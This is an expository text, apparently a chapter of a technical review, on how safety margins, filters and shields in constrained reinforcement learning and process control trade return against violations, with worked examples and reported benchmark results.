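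The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the environment and the filter do not change, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, for instance, arbitrarily large ones are possible, so there may be no action certain to be safe.

The agent also has to train with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller that did not account for its filter kept attempting unsafe actions, so the two worked against each other and the system oscillated.

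### Why the frontier can still fall

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, which may earn much less than the best policy under a looser limit. Suppose the delivery robot has its usual three policies (parked, slow route and fast route) and can also use an empty aisle, with a return of 30 and no cost. At a limit of 25, its best return is still 80. At a limit of zero, its best return is 30, and a perfect filter lets it earn all 30. The difference of 50 comes from the stricter limit, and no filter can recover it.

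If the filter also blocks the empty aisle, the robot has to park and loses the last 30 as well. The same proof applies to an overly strict filter that always allows at least one action, so the agent converges to the best return the filter permits. Any loss beyond what the true limit causes therefore comes from blocking safe actions.

Real filters block some safe actions because their designers do not know the system exactly. If the designer of the car's filter assumes, to allow for wear, that the brakes can slow the car at only 1 m/s², the filter takes control 8 metres from the wall instead of 4. The extra 4 metres are a safety margin, and the theorem does not guarantee that adding them leaves return unchanged.

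### Two filters in Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, with five seeds per method. In their Goal task, the car drove to a fixed target among four fixed pillars, inside a square wall. In Circle, it drove fast around a circle inside a wall. They built two filters around a fallback policy trained to avoid failure:

- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the car can come to a stop safely.
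- The value filter uses a neural network to estimate whether the car is safe, and switches to the fallback policy when the estimate falls below a threshold.

The rollout filter had no violations in either task. The value filter had some, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm, run here without a filter but with each episode ending at the first violation.

In Goal, both filtered agents matched SAC's return, and CPO caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout filter got a clearly higher return than the others, probably because the filter kept it from wasting training time on crashes.

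These tasks are a weak test of whether safety reduces return. The circle lies inside the wall, and the shortest path to the target often misses the pillars, so the policy with the highest return may already be safe. Crashing also stopped SAC from collecting more reward, which gave it a strong incentive to be safe.

The count of zero violations also excludes any that occurred while the fallback policy was learning. Training that policy took 2 million simulated steps, compared with 100,000 for the driving policy in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. A designer can reuse a filter for other tasks in the same environment, which spreads this training across them.

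The rollout filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense either. It blocks every unsafe action, but it can also block one that a better fallback policy would have made safe. The results suggest that any such blocking did little harm in these two tasks.

### Matching the margin to the uncertainty

When a perfect filter is unavailable, a designer can still try to add caution only where it is needed. Suppose a robot knows the cost of each of nine aisles to within 1 unit and that of a tenth to within 10. A uniform margin wide enough for the tenth aisle adds 10 to every estimate. A selective margin adds 10 to the tenth and only 1 to the others, so the robot can keep using the familiar aisles almost freely.

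Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took an early step in this direction with an algorithm called CAL. It trains several cost networks from different starting weights and adds k standard deviations of their estimates to the average, so the margin is wide where the networks disagree. Wu and colleagues warn that this pessimism can hold back return, so CAL also adjusts the Lagrange multiplier:

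effective λ = max(0, λ − b × (limit − estimated cost)),

where b is a positive constant. Suppose λ is 2 and b is 0.2. If the estimated cost is 5 below the limit, the effective multiplier drops to 1 at once, and if it is 5 above, the multiplier rises to 3. An ordinary multiplier would take many updates to adjust, and the agent would stay too cautious in the meantime.

This steadier training keeps the agent near one good policy, where it collects enough data for the networks' estimates to agree. The margin then shrinks because the estimates have improved, instead of following a fixed schedule like FlexDOME's. Wu and colleagues tested CAL on two tasks with six seeds. With k = 0.5, it had far fewer violations during training than versions without the adjusted multiplier, even one with k = 2, so at least in these tasks, stabilising the learner reduced violations more than quadrupling k did.

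### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, compare selective and even caution more directly. An existing method, the conservative safety critic, trains its cost network to overestimate cost broadly. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) gives each overestimate a weight of

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1),

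where u measures how uncertain the network is. A familiar, low-cost action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1. An unfamiliar, high-cost action with u = 10 gets 4.8, about 50 times as much.

USC is also designed to reduce the uncertainty itself. It picks the most uncertain examples and trains the network towards the average cost of similar but less uncertain ones, giving the closest examples the most weight.

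Bethell and colleagues tested the critics on six simulated tasks with five runs each. The table shows average return and cost per episode during training:

| Task | Cost limit | No safety critic: return / cost | Conservative critic: return / cost | USC: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
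| CarButton1 | 5 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | −4.36 / 8.19 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

USC had a higher return and a lower cost than the conservative critic in CarGoal2, CarButton2 and FetchReach, where a robot arm reaches for a target. In CarButton1 its return and cost were both higher, and in HalfCheetah its return was lower and its cost much lower. Overall, the results favour selective caution, but they varied so much between runs that no single task is conclusive. In CarButton2, for example, USC's advantage in return was 1.24, while the standard error of the conservative critic's return was 2.44.

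Selective caution also did not make the agents reliably safe, since USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks. The headline claim of about 40% fewer violations is for CarButton1, relative to the agent without a safety critic.

In ten test runs after training, USC pressed the correct button every time in both button tasks. The conservative critic succeeded in 70% of runs in CarButton1 and 80% in CarButton2. But USC's average cost in CarButton1 was 15.9, twice the conservative critic's 7.9 and three times the limit, so part of its better performance there probably came from taking more risks.

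The best evidence for the mechanism comes from maps of predicted cost in CarGoal2. An agent learns which way is safer from the slope of predicted cost, meaning how it changes between nearby actions. If the critic predicts about the same cost everywhere near a hazard, the agent can't tell which way leads out. The error in these slopes was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic and 0.10 for USC.

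### Remembering danger

MICE, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, places its extra cost near states where the agent has already incurred a cost. It stores these states in a memory and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones:

extra cost = √(sum of 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001) over the ten states).

If all ten are at distance 0, the extra cost is 3.2. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and to 0.10 at a distance of 1, before MICE rescales these figures. A robot that has driven into a hazard therefore becomes more cautious in similar places but not on open floor.

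Gao and colleagues tested MICE with six seeds on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks, with a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than the algorithms it builds on, CPO and a Lagrangian method, and its return was generally similar. CPO had a higher return in the car's Goal task, but it exceeded the cost limit there.

Replacing the extra cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the return in all three cases, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A wider margin can therefore both lower the return and increase violations, at least when it interferes with learning.

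But the comparison may be unfair to even margins. Gao and colleagues describe the constant both as a replacement for the extra cost, which applies at every step, and as an addition to the estimate of total cost. If a constant of 3 applied at full weight at every step, it would add up to 300 with their discount factor of 0.99, and no policy could meet a limit of 25. A fairer test would give the even and selective margins the same average size, which neither MICE's experiments nor USC's do.

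### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction sets a margin large enough to cover a required share of a model's past errors, say 98%. If the next error comes from the same process as the past ones and their order carries no information, the margin will cover it with at least that probability, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

With 100 past errors and a 98% target, the bound is the 99th smallest error. This method does not assume that errors are normally distributed, and it avoids the very wide margins given by Chebyshev's inequality.

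Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use conformal margins in a safety filter, which they call a shield. Their simulated robots face different gravity, friction, mass and other physical properties in each episode and have to infer the effects from how they move. The shield works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every hazard, its policy acts unchecked.
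2. Otherwise, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would lead.
3. It accepts an action if the predicted distance to the nearest hazard exceeds the required distance by more than twice the conformal bound. The bound counts twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard could be wrong.
4. It picks at random from the accepted actions with the most room. If it accepts none, it picks the sampled action that leaves the most room.

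If the bound is 0.03 metres, the margin is 0.06 metres. If the predictions become three times as accurate, the margin falls to 0.02 metres. The robots were close enough to a hazard to need the full check in only 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task.

Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a penalty for risky actions during training and applied both to RCPO, a Lagrangian-type algorithm. With ten sampled actions per check and three seeds, the results at the end of training were:

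| Task | RCPO return | RCPO cost rate | Shielded return | Shielded cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.35 | 2.50% | 16.40 | 2.29% |
| Point Button | 8.97 | 1.69% | 8.22 | 1.98% |
| Point Circle | 30.78 | 2.47% | 29.97 | 2.16% |
| Car Goal | 15.64 | 2.23% | 13.65 | 1.84% |
| Car Button | 5.74 | 1.89% | 5.52 | 1.92% |
| Car Circle | 11.83 | 1.58% | 11.61 | 1.44% |

The cost rate fell in four of these tasks, but the return fell in five. Only Point Goal improved on both, and by less than the variation between seeds. Changing the number of sampled actions between 5, 20 and 50 had no consistent effect. Kwon and colleagues report a better balance between safety and return than other algorithms achieved when the robots were tested with more obstacles and physical properties outside the training range. An adaptive margin should help most under those conditions.

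Their theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

δ + (share of steps with no acceptable action) × (1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted failure rate of the conformal bound, here 2%. If the shield finds no acceptable action in 5% of steps, the limit is 6.9%. Even the best case, 2%, is a weak guarantee in these tasks, since RCPO without the shield was already below 2% in three of the six above.

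### Errors the agent cannot recognise

Selective margins are narrow where the agent is confident, so they give little protection when it is confident and wrong. CAL's networks all learn from the same data, and a hazard missing from that data can make them all underestimate the cost. Suppose five networks estimate a policy's cost at 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1, but such a hazard makes the true cost 20. With k = 2, the cautious estimate is only 3.3.

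The other methods have similar gaps. MICE adds extra cost only when a danger resembles one the agent has already met, so it adds none at the first encounter with a new kind of hazard. USC estimates uncertain costs from similar examples, so it could miss a small hazard between two safe places. Bethell and colleagues found that USC's errors generally rose with its estimated uncertainty, but that average trend can hold even if a few dangerous states have confident, wrong estimates.

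Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee also holds only on average. Over 1,000 steps, a 98% bound allows about 20 errors larger than the bound. If the robot is close to a hazard for only 20 steps, all of these larger errors could fall within those steps.

The guarantee also depends on future errors resembling past ones, but a robot's errors change as it moves to new places. Kwon and colleagues therefore keep updating the bound during the episode, though for the first 100 steps they only collect errors and do not apply it. They warn that users could trust the shield too much in extreme conditions that its training data barely covered.

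Some of these problems don't appear in simulation. Oh and colleagues' rollout filter is only as reliable as its predictions, and in a benchmark it can make them with an exact copy of the world the car drives in. On a real road, the filter would need a margin for the difference between the simulator and the car. None of the experiments in this section used a physical robot.

An even margin has one advantage here, since a margin of 5 covers any underestimate of up to 5, whether or not the agent suspects it. Combining a small fixed margin with a selective one therefore seems sensible for real machines, even though the fixed margin will usually reduce return.

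### Splitting a measured loss

When an agent earns less after a designer adds a margin, part of the loss may be unavoidable at its new cost, and the rest comes from falling below the return–cost frontier. Let R₀ be the return without the margin, R₁ the return with it, and c₁ the cost with it. Then

R₀ − R₁ = (R₀ − F(c₁)) + (F(c₁) − R₁),

where F(c₁) is the best return that any policy can earn at cost c₁. The first bracket is the unavoidable part. If the agent was on the frontier without the margin, this part is the loss from moving along it. The second bracket is the avoidable part, which is zero unless the agent is timid or badly trained.

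The original delivery robot, without the empty aisle, earns a return of 80 at a cost limit of 25. After its designer adds a margin of 15, its cost is 10 and its return is 45. The best possible return at a cost of 10 is 60, so 20 of the 35 lost was unavoidable at that cost and the other 15 was avoidable.

In real tasks F is unknown, but any policy with the same or a lower cost gives a minimum for it, and so does a mixture of policies. Three earlier results show how much the split can vary. The calculations take the averages at face value and assume that standing still has no cost and no return:

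| Case | Measured loss | Unavoidable, at most | Avoidable, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic in CarButton2, compared with no safety critic | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |
| CPO's margin with 2,000 point robots | 7.01 | 0.47 | 6.54 |
| CAP in HalfCheetah, κ = 1 instead of adaptive | 363 | 331 | 32 |

In CarButton2, USC earned a higher return than the agent with no safety critic and had a lower safety cost than the conservative critic. So none of the return lost with the conservative critic was necessary for safety.

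For the point robots, the comparison is with a mixture of standing still and the policy that Lim and Yoo trained with 32,000 robots. At the same cost of 13.88, the mixture would have a return of 14.10 instead of 7.56. But training that policy took 16 times as many robots, so a designer with only 2,000 might not be able to recover the avoidable part of the lost return.

In HalfCheetah, reward and cost both depend on speed, so most of the lost return was probably unavoidable at the lower cost. Recovering it would require letting the robot run faster, which the cost limit allowed.

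## Weighing lost return against occasional violations

Once a designer has recovered the avoidable part of the lost return, any wider margin lowers the return. Someone then has to decide how much return to give up to make violations rarer. The simplest way is to express the harm of a violation in units of return and choose the margin that minimises lost return plus expected harm.

### The best margin

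Write L for the harm of one violation. The quantity to minimise is

F(d) − F(d − m) + L × (probability of a violation with margin m).

A slightly wider margin loses a little more return. It prevents only those violations in which the error would have just exceeded the old margin. Widening is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents is greater than the return it loses, so at the best margin the two are equal:

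price of one more unit of margin = L × (probability density of the error at m).

The left-hand side is the shadow price.

Suppose a heating controller must keep a room above 20 °C. The day's lowest temperature misses the controller's target by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation s of 0.5 °C. Each degree of margin adds €2 a day to the heating bill, which is the price p. One standard deviation of margin therefore adds p × s = €1 a day. Solving the equation for normal errors and a constant price gives

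m = s × √(2 ln(L / (2.51 × p × s))),

where 2.51 is √(2π). The best margins are:

| Harm of one cold day (L) | Best margin | Target temperature | Chance of a cold day | Extra heating per day | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 1.66 s | 20.83 °C | 4.8% | €1.66 | €0.48 |
| €100 | 2.72 s | 21.36 °C | 0.33% | €2.72 | €0.33 |
| €1,000 | 3.46 s | 21.73 °C | 0.027% | €3.46 | €0.27 |

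A hundredfold increase in harm only about doubles the margin because large errors are rare under a normal distribution. Going from 2.72 to 3.46 standard deviations makes the error density ten times lower, enough to offset a tenfold increase in L. Even if L were a million times p × s, the best margin would be only 5.1 standard deviations.

If L is less than about 2.5 times p × s, the best margin is zero. For example, if a cold day is valued at €2, no amount of extra heating would pay for itself.

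A designer who doesn't know L exactly should err on the high side. If the true harm is €100 and the designer assumes €1,000, the daily total is €0.44 higher than it needs to be. If the true harm is €1,000 and the designer assumes €100, the total is €2.30 too high.

Mistakes about s matter more than mistakes about L. Suppose L is €100 and the true standard deviation is 1 °C instead of 0.5 °C. The margin of 1.36 °C then covers only 1.36 standard deviations, and the chance of a cold day is 8.7% instead of 0.33%. Measuring the errors accurately is therefore usually more useful than refining L.

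### Heavy tails and rising prices

The slow growth depends on the normal distribution. Some errors have heavier tails, which means that very large errors are more common. The table compares normal errors with errors that follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, scaled to have the same standard deviation:

| L / (p × s) | Best margin, normal errors | Best margin, heavy-tailed errors | Violation probability, heavy-tailed errors |
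|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.66 s | 1.23 s | 6.1% |
| 100 | 2.72 s | 2.64 s | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 3.46 s | 4.92 s | 0.17% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.08 s | 28.2 s | – |

When harms are mild, the margin for heavy-tailed errors is narrower than the margin for normal errors, because more of the errors are small. When harms are severe, it is much wider, and each tenfold increase in L multiplies it by about 1.8. A designer who wrongly assumes normal errors when L is 1,000 times p × s will choose a margin of 3.46 standard deviations and have about 17 times as many violations as expected.

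The best margin is smaller when the return lost per unit of margin rises, which is the opposite effect. The delivery robot loses 1.33 of return per unit of margin up to 15 units, and 6 per unit after that. Suppose the estimate of its expected cost has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, and L is the harm per episode of running a policy that is over the limit. At L = 1,000, the best margin is 14.3. For any L between about 1,500 and 6,800, it is exactly 15, because the next unit would lose 4.5 times as much return as the last. At L = 10,000, it is 15.6, but it would be 17.9 if the loss had stayed at 1.33 per unit.

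### Energy and comfort in buildings

Some tasks, such as building climate control, can tolerate occasional violations. A slightly cold room is unpleasant but rarely dangerous, and European standards allow room temperatures to leave the comfort range for a small part of the year.

In *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts for energy efficient building*, Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues (2012) simulated a year of heating, cooling, ventilation, blinds and lighting. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is 1 °C outside the comfort range for one hour. They considered about 70 kelvin-hours a year a reasonable limit.

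One study used a controller with weather forecasts and a chance constraint for a room in Lugano. It varied the permitted violation probability and plotted energy use against discomfort. Reducing discomfort from 70 to 40 kelvin-hours a year raised primary energy use by 10%.

If the room's energy bill is €300 a year and rises in proportion to energy use, avoiding 30 kelvin-hours adds €30, or €1 per kelvin-hour. A building manager who stops at 70 implicitly values avoiding those kelvin-hours at less than €1 each on average.

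A better controller can reduce both lost return and violations. In all six cases that Oldewurtel and colleagues compared, their controller used less energy than the usual rule-based one, and in four it also reduced discomfort.

Langner, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control of distributed energy resources in residential buildings*, compared three ways of handling forecast errors in a simulated house with a heat pump, solar panels and a battery. The standard controller trusted the forecast and had no margin. The stochastic controller allowed a 10% violation probability, and the robust controller guarded against the worst case. They tested three winter days on which the forecast was too warm. For a poorly insulated house, the day's electricity bill and discomfort were:

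| Forecast error | Standard | Stochastic | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | €15.19, 0.46 Kh | €15.23, 0.26 Kh | €15.49, 0 Kh |
| Medium | €14.73, 0.21 Kh | €14.78, 0.08 Kh | €15.34, 0 Kh |
| Low | €11.23, 0.01 Kh | €11.26, 0 Kh | €11.74, 0 Kh |

Spread evenly over a year, 70 kelvin-hours is 0.19 kelvin-hours a day. The stochastic controller met this limit on two of the three days and added less than 0.4% to the bill. The robust controller avoided all discomfort but added between 2% and 4.5% to the bill.

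The last reductions in violations cost the most per kelvin-hour. On the day with the high forecast error, the stochastic controller removed 0.20 kelvin-hours for €0.04, or about €0.20 per kelvin-hour. Lowering its permitted violation probability to 0.1% removed nearly all the rest for another €0.10, or roughly €0.40 per kelvin-hour. The robust controller cost a further €0.16 for almost no additional improvement. On the day with the low forecast error, it added €0.51 to avoid 0.01 kelvin-hours, or about €50 per kelvin-hour.

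Some of the apparent saving from having no margin came from breaking the limit. With a perfect forecast, the first day's bill would have been €15.28, more than the standard controller's, because that controller did not heat the house enough. The robust controller's bill was €0.21 higher than the perfect-forecast bill, compared with €0.30 higher than the standard controller's.

Langner and colleagues leave open how to choose the permitted violation probability. They suggest adjusting it during operation according to the discomfort and forecast errors observed so far.

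### Back-off in chemical plants

Chemical engineers have long treated the back-off from a constraint as an economic loss. For a small back-off from a binding constraint, the loss is roughly the shadow price times the back-off. *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (2014) looks for the operating point that loses the least profit while keeping the plant within its constraints despite disturbances.

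*Economic Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2017) gives the example of a product that must be at least 95% pure. The purity sensor can be off by 1 percentage point, and imperfect control makes the purity vary by another 2. If the product goes directly to a customer, the plant has to aim for 98%. If it goes into a large mixing tank first, the variation averages out and the plant can aim for 96%.

Suppose each extra percentage point of purity adds €1,000 a day to the energy bill. The back-off then costs €3,000 a day without the tank and €1,000 with it, so the tank is worth up to €2,000 a day. By the same calculation, better control that halved the variation from 2 points to 1 would save the plant without a tank €1,000 a day by letting it aim for 97%.

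This approach, which Skogestad calls "squeeze and shift", first reduces the variation and then moves the target closer to the limit. It lowers the loss without allowing more violations. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) apply a similar idea to predictive control by designing the controller so that the variables at their limits vary as little as possible while the others stay within their own limits.

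Prices also determine which constraints bind. In another of Skogestad's examples, two distillation columns separate a mixture into three products, one of which sells for twice as much as the others. When energy is cheap, it pays to make the two cheaper products purer than required, because this keeps the valuable one out of them. A modest margin on those two purity limits therefore does not reduce profit.

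Larger safety margins make aircraft heavier, and the extra weight burns more fuel on every flight. Engineers therefore commonly design aircraft structures to carry 1.5 times the expected maximum load, compared with about 2 times for buildings, although a crash is no less serious than a collapse. They compensate with stricter quality control and maintenance, another way of reducing variation before reducing the margin.

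### Irreversible harm

The rule is much less useful when a violation could kill someone. Suppose a robot's position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a designer judges that hitting a pedestrian is a million times as bad as widening the margin by that amount. The best margin is about 0.5 metres if the errors are normal, but 2.8 metres if they follow the heavy-tailed distribution in the table above.

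It is hard to determine by testing which is right. With normal errors, the violation probability at the best margin is about 1 in 5 million per decision. To be 95% confident that the probability is that low, testers would need about 16 million independent decisions without a violation. The margin therefore depends mainly on an assumption about errors that nobody has observed.

Designers have better options than relying on such a calculation. They can use hardware that keeps the error within a known bound, such as an independent sensor that triggers the brakes. They can also reduce the harm a collision would do, for example by slowing the robot. Halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, which makes injury less likely.

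Too much anaesthetic can suppress breathing and lower blood pressure, while too little can leave a patient aware during surgery, so a margin against one danger brings the patient closer to the other. One common monitor scores brain activity from 0 to 100, and the usual target range for general anaesthesia is 40 to 60. If an automatic controller's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, a margin of two standard deviations on each side leaves 50 as the only permitted target. The score would still be outside the range 4.6% of the time. No target would satisfy a wider margin, so reducing the controller's error is the only way to make it safer.

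### Objections to a single sum

One objection is that some harms cannot be averaged out. A thousand deliveries that each arrive a minute early do not make up for an injured pedestrian, even if the total is positive. A limit on average cost has the same weakness. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that excessive caution most of the time can offset rare catastrophes in the average.

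Supporters of the sum can reply that any useful activity carries some risk of serious harm, so refusing to compare return with harm does not avoid the choice. This is a good reason to compare them, but it doesn't show that harm should count in proportion to its probability. Someone could reasonably give up more return to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of a death than to avoid a certain loss with the same expected value.

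Using a single L for every violation also leaves out severity and duration. A room that is 0.1 °C too cold for a minute counts the same as one that is 10 °C too cold all night. Kelvin-hours include both, but on that measure ten hours at 1 °C below the limit equals one hour at 10 °C below, which may be wrong for a frail resident.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of duration called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It works as follows:

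1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes collected between policy updates, take the highest of these values.
3. Average the results over a stretch of training, such as the first third. To focus on the most dangerous behaviour, average only the highest values, such as the top 10%.

A 50-step episode with 10 unsafe steps scores 0.2 if those steps are consecutive and 0.02 if no two are adjacent.

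Eckel and colleagues tested this on Circle2D, a simple task in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden region. They compared CPO with WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes. On the hardest level, both had unsafe steps 11% of the time during training. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC had much longer unsafe runs. This probably understates the difference, because CPO's figure uses the worst of ten episodes in each batch, while WCSAC's batches contained only one. The results are averages over three seeds.

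EMCC has to be read alongside the total cost. WCSAC's final policy on this task had a cost of almost zero, while CPO's was 8.3, above the limit of 5. A third algorithm, TRPO-Lagrangian, had an EMCC of only 0.19 late in training because it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden region, but its final cost was 9. EMCC also ignores how severe a violation is, so a step that destroys the robot adds no more than a step just over the boundary.

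Another objection is that whoever chooses the margin may not bear all the harm. Suppose a delivery company gains €1 per trip for each standard deviation of margin it gives up. A collision does €10,000 of harm to a pedestrian, but the company expects to pay €100 per collision. With normal errors, the company's best margin is 2.72 standard deviations. Counting the full harm, it would be 4.07. The narrower margin earns the company €1.36 more per trip but makes collisions about 140 times as likely, adding about €33 of expected harm to pedestrians per trip.

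Making the company liable for the full harm would correct its incentives. But pedestrians could still object that they did not agree to the risk and may gain nothing from the deliveries. Adding up gains and harms does not account for this objection, because the total is the same no matter who bears the harm.

Finally, L is often unknown. The margin is not very sensitive to L when errors are normally distributed, so a rough estimate may be enough for a heating system. The rule is least reliable when a violation would be catastrophic, because L is then harder to estimate and the tails of the error distribution matter more.

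### Limits on probability

Designers who don't want to put a value on harm often use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a violation. They can set the cap at 1%, for example, without discussing how bad a violation would be. Capone and colleagues note that a low probability of violation is often acceptable in building climate control, process control and power systems.

But the choice still implies a value. With normal errors and a constant price, a permitted probability is the best choice only for one level of harm:

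| Permitted probability | Margin | Implied harm of one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 s | 9.7 × p × s |
| 1% | 2.33 s | 37.5 × p × s |
| 0.1% | 3.09 s | 297 × p × s |

In the heating example, where p × s is €1, choosing a 1% limit means acting as if a cold day did €37.50 of harm. If energy prices double and the designer keeps the same limit, the implied harm doubles to €75, although the cold is no worse for the occupants. This calculation is a useful check because people may find it easier to judge whether €37.50 is reasonable than whether 1% is.

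A chance constraint fails when violations differ in severity, because it limits how often they happen but not how bad they are. It can also concentrate harm, since a 1% limit for a whole building would allow every violation to fall on the person in the coldest room. Separate limits for each room prevent this but usually require wider margins.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst outcomes are. At the 10% level, it is the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in another 10. Its average cost is 19, but its CVaR at the 10% level is 100. The policy meets a limit of 25 on average cost but exceeds the same limit on CVaR.

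CVaR takes severity into account, but it still averages costs within the tail. A limit of 25 on average cost can allow a catastrophic cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40. If all other episodes have no cost, the same limit on CVaR allows one in 400 at the 10% level and one in 4,000 at the 1% level. The level and the limit together therefore determine how often catastrophes are allowed in exchange for higher return, and a designer who considers any catastrophe unacceptable can rule them out only by setting the limit to zero.

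Estimating CVaR also takes a lot of data. The worst 1% of 1,000 episodes is only ten, and a catastrophe that happens once in 4,000 episodes will probably not be among them.

A stricter constraint doesn't help if the algorithm fails to enforce it. In Safety-Gymnasium's Point Circle task, Eckel and colleagues gave WCSAC and CPO a cost limit of 25. WCSAC was designed to control cost in the worst half of episodes, but its average cost in that half was 140, and its return was 1.3. CPO limits only the average cost over all episodes, yet its worst half averaged 24, and its return was 35.5.

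### Limits on the excess

A further option is to limit positive violations, so that safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. The algorithm in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* applies this to individual episodes by limiting the average of

max(0, episode's cost − limit).

Its experimenters compared this with an ordinary limit on average cost in CarGoal1, a driving task with a cost limit of 25. They trained some agents to handle a range of limits and others for a single limit, with five seeds each:

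| Training | What the constraint limits | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of limits | Average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Range of limits | Excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Single limit | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Single limit | Excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

For agents trained on a range of limits, switching to the excess constraint reduced the share of episodes over the limit by about three-quarters and lowered the return by only 2%. For agents trained on a single limit, it nearly eliminated such episodes but lowered the return by 18%. The 2% figure probably understates the loss, because the baseline agent was not the best available. The agent with a return of 33.3 was almost 10% below the highest return in the table.

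This constraint also implies a trade-off between the size of violations and their frequency. An average excess of zero may be impossible, so the algorithm allows a small tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1, an excess of 0.1 in every episode is acceptable, and so is an excess of 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000. A designer can give large excesses more weight, for example by squaring them, but then has to decide how much worse a large excess is than a small one.
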